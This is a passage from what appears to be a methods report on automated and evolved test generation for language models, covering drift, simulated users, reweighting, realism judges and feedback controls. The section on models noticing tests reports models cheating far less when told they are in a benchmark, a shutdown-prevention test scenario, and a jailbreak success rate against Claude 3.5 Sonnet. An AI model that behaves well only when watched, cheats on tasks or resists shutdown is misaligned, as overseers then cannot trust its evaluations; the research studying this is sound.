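Researchers studied this drift in human writers before language models were used to write the tests. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to write questions about the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups. Two groups saw the answers of a model, either BERT or ELECTRA, and earned a bonus for each question it got wrong. The third group wrote without a model. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups' questions comes from the attempt to fool a model or from chance.

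The mix of questions shifted away from the target's strengths. In sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 from the group without a model began with "when", compared with 103 from the workers who tried to fool BERT and 50 among the questions that did fool it. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so questions about them rarely earned a bonus. A few workers also strayed from the intended skill and, against the instructions, asked about the passage itself, for instance which number in it was "one digit less" than the largest.

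The researchers then trained models on equal amounts of each kind of question. Training on questions written to fool a model helped on tests that other researchers had built the same way, raising RoBERTa's scores by 6 to 9 percentage points on three of them. But the questions written without a model worked better on most of 12 other question-answering datasets. With BERT, they gave significantly better results on nine of the 12, by more than 10 points on six of them.

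The study also separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, RoBERTa scored 66.4% after training on questions written without a model. It scored 65.4% after training on a random sample of questions from workers trying to fool BERT, and 60.0% after training on only the questions that fooled BERT. Most of the loss came from selecting the successful questions, and a search for failures makes the same kind of selection. Some of the loss may reflect faulty questions rather than drift, because other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions and selecting for failure raises the share of faulty ones.

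The results looked different after many more rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected 20 rounds of natural language inference examples based on ten paragraphs. One group of workers wrote without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. At least three other workers labelled each example. The researchers then trained copies of the same starting model, one on each group's examples, and tested them on about 1,000 examples that experts had written without a model.

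Ordinary examples gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the examples written against the retrained model led to 26% fewer errors than the ordinary ones, and those written against the fixed model came in between. Retraining probably forced the writers to keep looking for new weaknesses, since a trick stopped earning a bonus once the model had learned from it. A target under test doesn't learn between rounds, so a test loop is closer to the fixed-model group and needs some other pressure toward variety, such as a reward for novelty.

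Both studies measured how well the examples worked as training data, and neither used requests from real users of an assistant. Wallace and colleagues also wanted their expert examples to be challenging, so good results on them don't show that the training data resembled everyday use.

### Generated tests compared with real requests

Research on invented software packages offers a more direct comparison. Models asked for code often tell the programmer to install a *package*, a ready-made piece of software, and sometimes that package doesn't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 20,000 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, and about as many written by a language model. Each source had two sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of packages mentioned by the models that were invented.

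| Source of questions | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, first set | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.68 | 2.28 |
| Stack Overflow, second set | 1.82 | 3.46 | 2.56 | 3.04 | 4.15 | 3.10 |
| Model-written, first set | 5.37 | 3.79 | 4.56 | 5.37 | 4.97 | 4.79 |
| Model-written, second set | 6.28 | 4.19 | 5.13 | 6.15 | 5.70 | 5.44 |

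Every model invented packages more often when answering the model-written questions than the Stack Overflow ones, about twice as often on average. Nobody had selected the model-written questions for failure, so a base distribution can be very different from real use before any search begins. The models' ranking also changed with the source of the questions. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of invented packages on both Stack Overflow sets, but it tied for the highest on one model-written set and had the highest on the other.

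The models may have seen many of the Stack Overflow questions, along with good answers, in training, which would make the gap look larger than it is. GPT-5.4-mini also declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of all questions. If it skipped different kinds of questions in the two sources, its four rates aren't fully comparable.

In a conversation, the generator also has to behave like a user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real users with 24 simulated users pursuing the same goals. The goals came from 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model described how each user behaved, including how fully they specified a request and how they reacted to an answer. The researchers sorted these descriptions into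 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is zero for identical distributions.

Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. The most realistic simulated users differed from real ones by 0.246 in coding and 0.411 in writing. The writing result came from a model trained on WildChat, and the best general-purpose model got 0.466. Simulated users came fairly close to real ones in what they asked for and what background they gave, but less so in style and how they carried on the conversation. Part of the gap may be due to the assistant, since the simulated users talked to a newer model, Qwen3.5.

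When Mehri and colleagues compared raw text instead of descriptions of behaviour, all the simulated users looked close to real ones. A tester who measures drift only by wording could therefore miss most of it.

Unrealistic simulated users can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong, both of which can change how often an agent succeeds. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues made a similar comparison on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Switching the model that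 played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users also exposed different failures than the people did, which is a serious problem for a search whose main output is a list of failures.

### Controls on the search

Penalizing distance from the base distribution discourages any drift, but it can't fix an unrealistic base, such as the model-written programming questions. For freely written text, the tester also has to use a measurable proxy for the true distance, such as similarity in wording or the probability that a language model gives to the text. Neither proxy detects a fluent request that nobody has a reason to make.

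Seeds from real logs provide a better starting point. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) started from 1,452 Reddit posts about health and 1,248 about personal finance. GPT-4o turned the posts that asked for advice into a small set of general questions, and two researchers made the final selection. *Safe for Whom?* acknowledges that using a model for this step may introduce that model's biases. The questions also had to be ones anybody could ask, so the rewriting removed personal circumstances, which may be what makes some advice harmful.

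A model's worst weaknesses can also be rare in logs, because users may stop asking for things it does badly. And a realistic seed doesn't guarantee a realistic rewrite, since the dentist question could itself have come from a log.

A usage threshold, such as AutoBencher's minimum number of Wikipedia page views, keeps out obscure topics but not obscure questions about popular ones. Page views also reflect what people read in an encyclopedia, which may differ from what they ask a model about.

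Engineers who test aircraft and cars have made realism part of the search objective. *Adaptive stress testing* controls the chance events in a simulation and looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It searches for the sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_T that maximises

Σ log p(x_t),

where p(x_t) is the probability of the event at step t, given what has happened so far. Only sequences that end in failure count.

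Suppose a simulated car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In one, a sensor misses the pedestrian at a critical moment, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and everything else is normal. In the other, the pedestrian swerves toward the car ten times in a row, each time with a probability of 1 in 10. The log probabilities sum to −6.9 for the sensor error and −23.0 for the swerving. The search returns the sensor error because it is about ten million times as likely.

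*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The researchers found several categories of mid-air near-collision and reported them to the developers. They also searched for cases where ACAS X failed but an existing system, TCAS, did not. A tester could do the same with two versions of a language model and look for likely requests that only the new version gets wrong. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than an older technique, Monte Carlo tree search, and found failures that were more likely to occur.

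To apply this to language, the tester needs a model of what users write, perhaps a language model fine-tuned on logs. If that model is inaccurate, the search's estimates of which failures are likely will be too. The car study has the same limitation and lists better models of pedestrians and sensors as future work. With text, each extra word also lowers the probability of a request, so the search favours short requests.

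The most likely single failure can also account for a small share of all failures. For example, one failure might have a probability of 1 in 10,000, while another comes in a thousand variants, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. A search for the most likely failure would return the first, although the variants together are 100 times as common.

### Reweighting the results

When the search has changed how often each type of request appears, the tester can correct for that afterwards by weighting each result by its type's base share divided by its evolved share, as with the juggling problems. In the earlier example of facts (90% of requests), calculations (9%) and timetables (1%), the search raised the failure rate from 4.4% to 18% with mild tilting (β = 0.25) and to 76% with strong tilting (β = 0.1). Under mild tilting, facts make up 68.6% of the tests, so each result on a fact has a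 weight of 0.9/0.686, or 1.31. The table shows the average outcome for 1,000 tests.

| | Mild: tests | Mild: failures | Mild: weight | Mild: weighted failures | Strong: tests | Strong: failures | Strong: weight | Strong: weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 686 | 13.7 | 1.31 | 18 | 35 | 0.7 | 25.9 | 18 |
| Calculations | 141 | 28.2 | 0.64 | 18 | 21 | 4.2 | 4.27 | 18 |
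| Timetables | 173 | 138.2 | 0.058 | 8 | 944 | 755.3 | 0.0106 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180.1 | | 44 | 1,000 | 760.2 | | 44 |

Both searches average 44 weighted failures in 1,000 tests, or 4.4%, over many runs, but a single run under strong tilting can be far off. Facts make up 90% of real requests, and strong tilting leaves about 35 tests for estimating their failure rate. In roughly half of runs the model gets all of these right, and the overall estimate is about 2.6%. Each fact it gets wrong adds another 2.6 percentage points.

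The *effective number of tests* measures how much information the uneven weights cost:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each test. If all the weights are equal, this is simply the number of tests. Here the weights add up to 1,000 in both cases. Under mild tilting, their squares add up to about 1,238, so the effective number is 1,000²/1,238, or about 808. Under strong tilting, the squares add up to about 23,650, and the effective number is only about 42.

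The effective number is only a rule of thumb, because it doesn't account for where the failures are. With mild tilting, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is just under 0.6 percentage points, slightly below the 0.65 from 1,000 random requests, because the search loses some precision on facts but gains more on the requests that often fail. With strong tilting, the standard error is 2.3 points, more than half of the failure rate.

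The correction gives a failure rate for real use only if the tester knows the base shares and they match the shares in real use. If timetables make up 3% of real requests and facts 88%, the true failure rate is 6.0%, but the reweighted estimate will stay near 4.4% however many tests the tester runs. The tester can estimate the shares from a random sample of logs, though not very precisely for rare types. If timetables make up 1% of requests, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, give or take three.

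Weighting by type also assumes that the evolved tests are as hard as real requests of the same type. Suppose the search has made the factual questions harder, so that the target now fails on 10% of them instead of 2%. The reweighted estimate becomes 11.6%, even if the shares are known exactly. It is safest to use the evolved tests to find which types cause trouble, and then measure each type's failure rate on fresh requests from logs.

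### When the model notices the test

Reweighting can't correct appearance drift, because a model may behave differently on a staged request than on a real one of the same type. Current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute examined this in pre-release testing for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

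A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it is. The 96% also has no comparable figure from real use. If the model suspected a test just as often with real users, its behaviour in tests might still be representative.

It matters more whether the suspicion changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the evidence in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored them. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these figures don't measure the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

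A small experiment can measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

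A tester can repeat this comparison on a sample of evolved tests. A large drop in misconduct means the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. If misconduct doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may behave consistently or may have recognised the test without the extra line.

The target's awareness of being tested also affects the search. If the target behaves well whenever it recognises a test, obvious tests score poorly and the loop drops them, which favours realistic ones. But if the generator writes clumsy tests on one subject, the loop may stop testing that subject, and the lack of failures there will look like good behaviour.

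### Realism judges

A *realism judge* is a model that checks whether a test could pass for a real interaction. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back for a rewrite. The researchers also revised the seeds, adding specific names and places and making opportunities for misconduct less obvious. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced awareness of the test by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. The researchers focused mainly on awareness the target put into words. They expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

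Anthropic distinguishes suspicious cues in the environment, such as tool results that contradict each other, from those in the task, such as giving the model unusual authority. The classifier should remove the environment cues but keep the task cues, because a test of whether a model abuses its authority has to give it authority. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes removes too much or too little.

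Some of the tests became less effective as they became more realistic. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed or ignored the better-hidden opportunities. A lower misconduct score on a more realistic test may therefore mean just that the target missed the opportunity. The tester should report how often the target noticed the opportunity as well as how often it acted on it.

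A judge can also compare tests with real conversations. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge one transcript of each and asked which was the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly, so 50% means the judge is only guessing. The tests asked the target to fix a bug but included a check that no honest solution could pass. The win rate was 4.6% when Petri's auditor had to invent the whole setting, and 32.8% when the auditor had access to real system prompts, tool descriptions and code.

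The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often in the more realistic tests as in the older ones. This is mildly reassuring about the older tests, but the judge could still identify the improved ones about two times in three. A model that changes its behaviour only when it is almost certain it isn't being tested might not have done so yet.

Real materials don't help much if the scenario is strange. Kissane and colleagues also tested a scenario in which the target learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with the materials, the win rate was close to zero. A more detailed and plausible scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to that scenario raised it to 19.3%.

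Realism judges also mistake real conversations for tests. When two real conversations were compared, the judge was more likely to pick the one with a harmful request as the test. A loop that discards everything a judge finds unrealistic would therefore lose some of the requests that matter most for safety. Harmful tests should instead be compared with real harmful requests, and ordinary tests with ordinary ones. The judge should also see each pair in both orders, in case it tends to favour one position.

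### When rare requests still matter

One reply to the worry that evolved tests drift away from typical use is that rare requests can still be important. A model with enough users will receive strange requests, and some people will send them on purpose.

Whether scale is a good argument depends on how rare the request has become. Suppose people send the original dentist question 100,000 times a day, and each rewrite makes it ten times rarer. After four rewrites, the model would still get the question ten times a day, but after ten rewrites, only about once every 270 years. The argument also depends on the harm, since ten wrong drug doses a day would justify a lot of work even if ten wrong arrival times might not.

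A failure's frequency in the logs is irrelevant if someone is looking for it. A person who wants help with a crime may try hundreds of odd prompts, and only one has to work. This argument holds only if the failure gives that person something they want and they can find the prompt with the access they have.

Some attacks depend on what ordinary users ask. An attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent and put malware there, but a victim will encounter the name only if a model suggests it in response to the victim's own question. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. These are much more useful to an attacker than a name that appears only after a series of contrived rewrites of the question. The danger is real but has been limited so far. About 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, and at least 23 of the packages that the models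 suggested had previously contained malware.

These arguments apply only to usage drift. If the dentist question has become a test of base-7 arithmetic, the model's failures on it are not evidence that the model is bad at planning journeys, no matter how many people use the model or how hard someone tries to make it fail.

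## Measuring whether the evolution worked

Papers on evolved tests often present a rising failure rate as evidence of success. *AutoSciBench* (2026), for example, describes a system that writes tasks for scientific agents and revises them after agents attempt them. Agents scored 22.4 percentage points lower on its computational biology tasks than on human-curated tasks, and 25.5 points lower in materials science. *EvoProbe* likewise reports that its second round of tasks was harder than its first.

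The failure rate can rise like this even if the search has learned nothing about the target. Faulty tests may have accumulated, the tests may have drifted to a harder subject, or the search may just have had more attempts. For example, if a target fails 10% of rewrites at random, a loop that writes five versions of each question and keeps the failures will find at least one for 41% of the questions, even though no version is harder than any other. The target will fail only 10% of the kept versions when it answers them again.

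Reviewers rated the tasks in *AutoSciBench* higher for quality than the human-curated ones, which makes it less likely that faulty tasks explain the whole drop. But generated and human-curated tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the revisions. Measuring that effect requires a control that differs from the loop in only one respect.

### An audit of test evolution

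*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, which Yunhao Liang and colleagues published in August 2026, applies several such controls to tests for programming problems. The programs under test are old submissions that a contest website had rejected, and a good test set makes as many of them as possible give a wrong output. The generator was one of two small Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B or Qwen3.5-9B. The procedure for each problem was as follows:

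1. Have the generator read the problem and up to three public examples, and write up to three tests.
2. Run each input on one program that the website had accepted, and use its output as the reference answer.
3. Choose up to three tests that together catch the most programs in one half of the rejected submissions. The score is the share of the other half that they catch. Then swap the halves and repeat.
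4. Freeze the chosen tests and run them on the other accepted programs. If any of these programs crashes or gives a different output, delete the test and don't replace it.

Step 3 stops tests from getting credit for the programs that were used to select them. Step 4 is the audit.

The researchers compared three ways of producing candidate tests. A single call to the generator produced up to three candidates. *Mutation* used fixed rules to add six altered copies of those inputs. *Resampling* called the generator two more times with the same prompt, so it also had up to nine candidates. The first column below shows mutation's apparent improvement over a single call before the audit, in percentage points. The other columns show the shares of rejected programs caught after the audit.

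| Problems | Generator | Apparent gain from mutation | Single call | Mutation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 development | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +10.6 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 39.2% |
| 142 development | Qwen3.5-9B | +13.4 | 40.6% | 39.1% | 48.8% |
| 114 external | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +11.6 | 10.6% | 12.7% | 23.6% |
| 114 external | Qwen3.5-9B | +12.6 | 12.9% | 15.1% | 21.1% |

The apparent gains of 10.6 to 13.4 points shrank to between −1.5 and +2.2 points. The researchers had used the development problems while building their method, but they fixed the procedure for the external problems before generating any tests and got similar results.

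Most of the lost gain came from inputs that broke the rules of the problem. For example, if a problem limits a list to 100 numbers, a mutation might produce a list of 101. If the reference program still prints something and a rejected program crashes, the procedure counts this as a success, even though the test hasn't found the rejected program's actual bug.

To check whether the audit had rejected the right tests, two doctoral students independently reviewed 300 of the rejected inputs without knowing which method had produced them. After weighting the sample to represent all rejected inputs, the researchers estimate that both students would call 94.4% invalid and 3.6% valid. The valid share was much higher for resampling (about 28%) than for mutation (about 2%), so the audit may have been too strict for resampled inputs. However, the resampling figure is based on only 50 inputs.

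Adding a second reference program revealed most of the problem. The apparent gain fell to between 3.6 and 4.3 points with two accepted programs as references, and to between 1.1 and 2.4 with three. With Qwen3.5-9B, mutation came out slightly ahead of resampling when there was one reference program, though within the margin of error, but fell 4 to 6 points behind when there were two.

Using the generator's own answers as the reference would have been much worse. Even on external inputs where all the accepted programs agreed, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's expected output matched theirs only 28% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B's matched 50% of the time.

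### Equal numbers of attempts

After the audit, resampling beat mutation by 6.0 to 18.8 points with the same number of candidates. Mutations of three inputs probably stay close to those inputs or break the rules, while a fresh call can produce a different idea.

An even simpler method applies the same kinds of mutation to the public examples that come with each problem, which takes no model calls. The resulting tests did surprisingly well, catching about 42% of the rejected programs on the development problems and 28% on the external ones, and beating resampling in three of the four comparisons. The public examples are a better starting point because they are known to be valid. Anyone who evolves tests from an existing benchmark can run a similarly simple baseline by applying fixed edits to the seed questions.

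The mutation experiment compares two kinds of open loop that share a final selection step. Because the mutations didn't depend on the results, the experiment doesn't show whether feedback works. The researchers tested feedback separately.

### Real feedback against scrambled feedback

In this second experiment, the generator ran for three rounds. In the later rounds, it received some of its earlier inputs, along with code names for the rejected programs that each input had caught and for those still uncaught. The researchers compared this with plain resampling and with *scrambled feedback*, which they call a placebo. It has the same format and number of earlier inputs, and about the same number of catches, but assigns the catches to inputs at random.

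For the juggling problems, scrambled feedback would list a problem with the fraction 3/5 as the one the target missed, when it had really missed one with 2/7. The generator's prompt would still be longer, and it would still include a list of earlier problems to avoid repeating and the fact that the target had failed once. If the failure rate rose as much as with real feedback, the information about 2/7 couldn't have caused the rise.

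The table shows the share of rejected programs caught after the audit. The last column gives the difference in percentage points between real and scrambled feedback, with its 95% interval.

| Problems | Generator | No feedback | Scrambled | Real | Real minus scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 external | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.6% | 17.4% | 17.5% | +0.1 (−1.6 to +1.8) |
| 114 external | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% | 24.4% | 23.9% | −0.5 (−2.1 to +1.1) |
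| 138 further | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4% | 31.0% | 33.0% | +2.0 (+0.1 to +3.9) |
| 138 further | Qwen3.5-9B | 49.9% | 54.4% | 54.7% | +0.3 (−1.4 to +2.0) |

The smaller model did worse with real feedback and the larger one did better, but scrambled feedback had nearly the same effect on each. Most of the change therefore came from the longer, multi-round prompt or from the general information about progress that both kinds of feedback contained. The smaller model also often got the format wrong. On the external problems, the program that collected the tests could read only about a quarter of its replies in the later rounds, compared with about four fifths of the larger model's.

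Only one of the four intervals excludes zero, and that result is fragile. With real feedback, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also produced slightly more usable tests per round (0.84 against 0.79). When the researchers equalised the number of usable candidates, the difference fell from +2.0 to −0.3 points. They made this adjustment after seeing the results and couldn't rerun the later rounds with the shortened histories, so the adjustment weakens the evidence for a benefit but doesn't rule one out.

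The experiment leaves the value of feedback unresolved. The researchers had decided in advance that, on the 138 further problems, a difference of less than 2 points either way would be too small to matter. They would call the two kinds of feedback equivalent only if the whole interval lay between −2 and +2, and call real feedback better only if the whole interval lay above +2. Neither model's interval met either condition, although Qwen3.5-9B's missed equivalence by only 0.03 points.

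The researchers also departed from their planned design in two ways. They devised the scrambled condition for the external problems only after seeing the results of real feedback. For the further problems, they lowered the required number of rejected programs per problem from 20 to 18 because too few problems from one of the two sources qualified. They made this change before generating any tests.

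The results may not extend to stronger generators or other subjects. Both models are small, belong to the same family and worked without extended reasoning, and every problem had one exact output. The generator also received unusually little feedback. It could learn which of its inputs had worked but had to guess why, because it knew the programs only by code names such as "program 7", which didn't describe their bugs, and never saw their code or output.

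### Why other studies found a benefit

Feedback led to harder questions in AutoBencher and in the experiments of Brown and colleagues. AutoBencher's generator received accuracies next to topics with ordinary names. Brown and colleagues' generator was told which questions the target had missed and often received the target's reasoning. A strong model can infer much more from this information than from a code name.

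Li and colleagues used weaker controls, however. In the version of AutoBencher without feedback, they asked the generator for important, difficult and varied topics but didn't show it the earlier topics or their scores. The list of topics could have helped even without the scores, by showing the generator what it had already tried. To separate the two effects, they could have kept the list and shuffled the scores among the topics.

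If AutoBencher's measured rates of faulty questions are right, those questions can't explain all of its gain from feedback. In history, feedback raised the best model's error rate by 18.3 points, and annotators found errors in 6.7% of the questions. Even if the best model failed every faulty question and the version without feedback had none, feedback would still have raised the error rate by 11.6 points. The same worst-case calculation leaves 8.5 points in economics and 25.9 in science.

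Feedback's effect on novelty, meaning how badly older benchmarks predict the models' results, is less certain.

| Subject | Novelty without feedback | Novelty with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.39 ± 0.10 |
| Economics | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Science | 0.35 ± 0.12 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |

The ranges overlap in all three subjects. Li and colleagues give no ranges for difficulty, so some of that gain could come from a lucky choice of topic.

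Brown and colleagues' experiments partly test whether longer prompts alone make the questions harder. Showing the target's reasoning made the prompt much longer in every subject, but consistently led to harder questions only in law. If length alone were responsible, the questions on misconceptions and politeness should have become harder too. Attaching each piece of reasoning to the wrong question, for example, would test this more directly.

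Some ablations compare a loop with a shorter version of itself. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* compares a benchmark before and after one round of feedback and revision. Any improvement could come from the feedback or from the extra work on the revised version. A fairer control would also revise the questions once, but without using the target's results.

Feedback that a generator can interpret probably helps it find harder tests. But none of these experiments shows how much of the gain would remain with scrambled feedback, so that control is worth running on any new loop.

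### What counts as equal cost

Two methods can generate the same number of candidates but use very different numbers of tokens. On the 138 further problems, real feedback raised the share of rejected programs that Qwen3.5-9B's tests caught from 49.9% to 54.7%. But plain resampling caught about 3.8 programs per thousand tokens, while the feedback loop caught 1.9. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the figures were 3.1 and 1.2. The loop used more tokens partly because later prompts included the history, and partly because the researchers had to run the later rounds separately for each half of the rejected programs.

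These averages don't show that more resampling would have been a better use of the extra tokens. Repeated calls increasingly produce inputs that the generator has already written, so later calls add less. The only way to find out is to compare both methods on the same token budget.

The budget should include calls to the generator, target and judge, as well as any human checking. Checking can be the largest part of the budget, and a method that produces many false failures needs more of it. Differences in the information each method receives can also skew the comparison. When Brown and colleagues tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 50 harmful requests, they succeeded on 32%, compared with 12% for PAIR, an existing method. But their attacking model had examples of earlier successful attacks in its prompt. Isolating the benefit of the new method would require giving PAIR the same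 examples.

### Running the tests again

A target may fail a test once by chance and pass it on every later attempt. For example, if half of 1,000 tests have a 2% chance of failure on each run and the other half have a 50% chance, the target fails about 10 of the first kind and 250 of the second on the first run, or 26% of all tests. If a tester keeps only those 260 tests, the failure rate on the new set is 100% by construction. On a second run, the target fails only about 125 of them, or 48%.

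In general, if p is the chance that the target fails a given test, the expected failure rate on the second run is

(average of p²) / (average of p),

where both averages are over all the original tests. Here this is 0.1252/0.26, or 48%. The second run shows how much the selection achieved, as three sets of tests with the same initial failure rate illustrate.

| Original tests | First run, all tests | Second run, failed tests only |
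|---|---|---|
| Every test has a 26% chance of failure | 26% | 26% |
| Half have a 2% chance and half have a 50% chance | 26% | 48% |
| 26% always fail and the rest never do | 26% | 100% |

Selection achieved nothing in the first row, because all the tests were equally hard, but in the last row it separated the hard tests from the easy ones perfectly. Reporting only the failures from the first run would give the same result in all three cases.

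The second run has to use fresh answers and exclude the one that led to the test's selection. Ten further runs are enough to sort most tests in the middle row. A test that the target fails 2% of the time has only a 1.6% chance of producing two or more failures in ten runs, and a test that it fails 50% of the time has only a 1.1% chance of producing fewer than two. If the target always gives the same answer, perhaps because the tester has turned off random sampling, rerunning the test adds nothing, but small changes to the wording can show whether the failure is stable.

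Repeating each test more times doesn't make up for having few tests. If a tester draws 50 tests at random from the middle row and runs each 20 times, treating the 1,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The correct figure is 3.6, because most of the error comes from which 50 tests were drawn. For this reason, Liang and colleagues averaged the repeated runs for each problem and calculated their intervals from how much those averages varied between problems.

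### Single attempts and consistent success

Repeated runs also matter for a target that looks almost perfect, because single-attempt accuracy doesn't show whether the same questions fail every time. A model that is right 97% of the time may fail the same 3% of questions on every attempt, or it may have a 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt. With four attempts at each question, the model would get 97% of the questions right every time in the first case, but only 88.5% in the second.

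*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this difference with 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. On a single attempt, the best five of 18 models scored 96% to 98%. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the versions in a family, they averaged 85.8%. When one success in the repeated attempts was enough, they scored 100%. They could do the tasks, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two ways of scoring ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

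The questions also show that a single failure is weak evidence of difficulty. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. With 20 answers per question, a question that each model gets wrong 3% of the time has a 46% chance of being kept. That suits a reliability benchmark, which is meant to contain tasks that models usually get right. If the goal is to find weaknesses, the same rule would fill the test set with questions that models rarely get wrong.

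A tester can run the same test repeatedly to measure how often the target fails it, and run close variants to check whether the failure depends on the exact wording.

### Bias against the model that selected the tests

Even valid tests with repeatable failures can rank models unfairly. In an invented example, three models answer 100 questions. Model A fails 10 and model B fails 12, including three that A also fails. Model C fails 15, all of which A and B get right.

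| Questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| The 10 that A failed | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| The 12 that B failed | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| The 19 that A or B failed | 47% | 37% | 100% |

Selecting questions with only A or only B makes the other look better. Using both puts A and B back in the right order, but C gets a perfect score although it is the weakest of the three. None of the questions that C fails are in the set, because A and B answered them correctly.

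Bowman and Dahl's main objection in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) is that selecting tests that a model fails rewards models that are "different without being better". A developer could exploit this by avoiding the training data of the model used to select the tests, so that the new model makes different mistakes. Selection also removes tests of whatever the original model does well, so the test set won't show if a later model loses one of those skills.

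Phang and colleagues measured the effect with a filter called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, then deletes the questions that most of the classifiers get right. When they filtered a test set with one of the 18 models and ranked all 18 on the remaining questions, the model used for filtering usually fell several places and never rose. They had fine-tuned the ranked models separately from the versions used for filtering, so the bias came from the shared pre-trained model. A new version of the same model may therefore face the same bias.

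Strong filtering also made the ranking noisier for every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, where random guessing gives about 33%. With the scores so close together, a few questions can change a model's position by several places.

A score well below chance is a useful warning sign. Hard questions can reduce a model to guessing, but consistently worse results suggest that the questions were chosen because of that model's particular mistakes. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most of the models that Phang and colleagues tried scored about as well as random guessing, but RoBERTa, which the question writers had tried to fool, scored clearly worse.

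### Held-out models and model pools

Running the tests on a held-out model can show whether failures are specific to the target. Suppose the target fails 10% of the open-loop tests and 50% of the closed-loop ones, while a held-out model fails 12% and 30%. The search has raised the target's failure rate by 40 points and the held-out model's by 18, so a little under half of the increase carries over and the rest is specific to the target. This comparison requires audited tests, because both models will fail a faulty test. It also requires fresh answers from the target, because otherwise some of its extra failures will be due to chance.

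The held-out model should come from a different family, because the bias followed the pre-trained model in Phang and colleagues' experiments. Using several held-out models is better, since any one of them may share a weakness with the target. A held-out model's score shouldn't go into the same ranking as the target's, because the held-out model may benefit in the same way as model C.

ArenaBencher reduces the influence of any single model by using a pool, but Liu and colleagues evaluated the finished benchmark on the same six models they had used to select its questions. Each question went through three rounds, each using three of the six models. If the draws had been random, a given model would have played no part in selecting about one question in eight. The procedure favoured models that had been used less often, so the real share is probably smaller.

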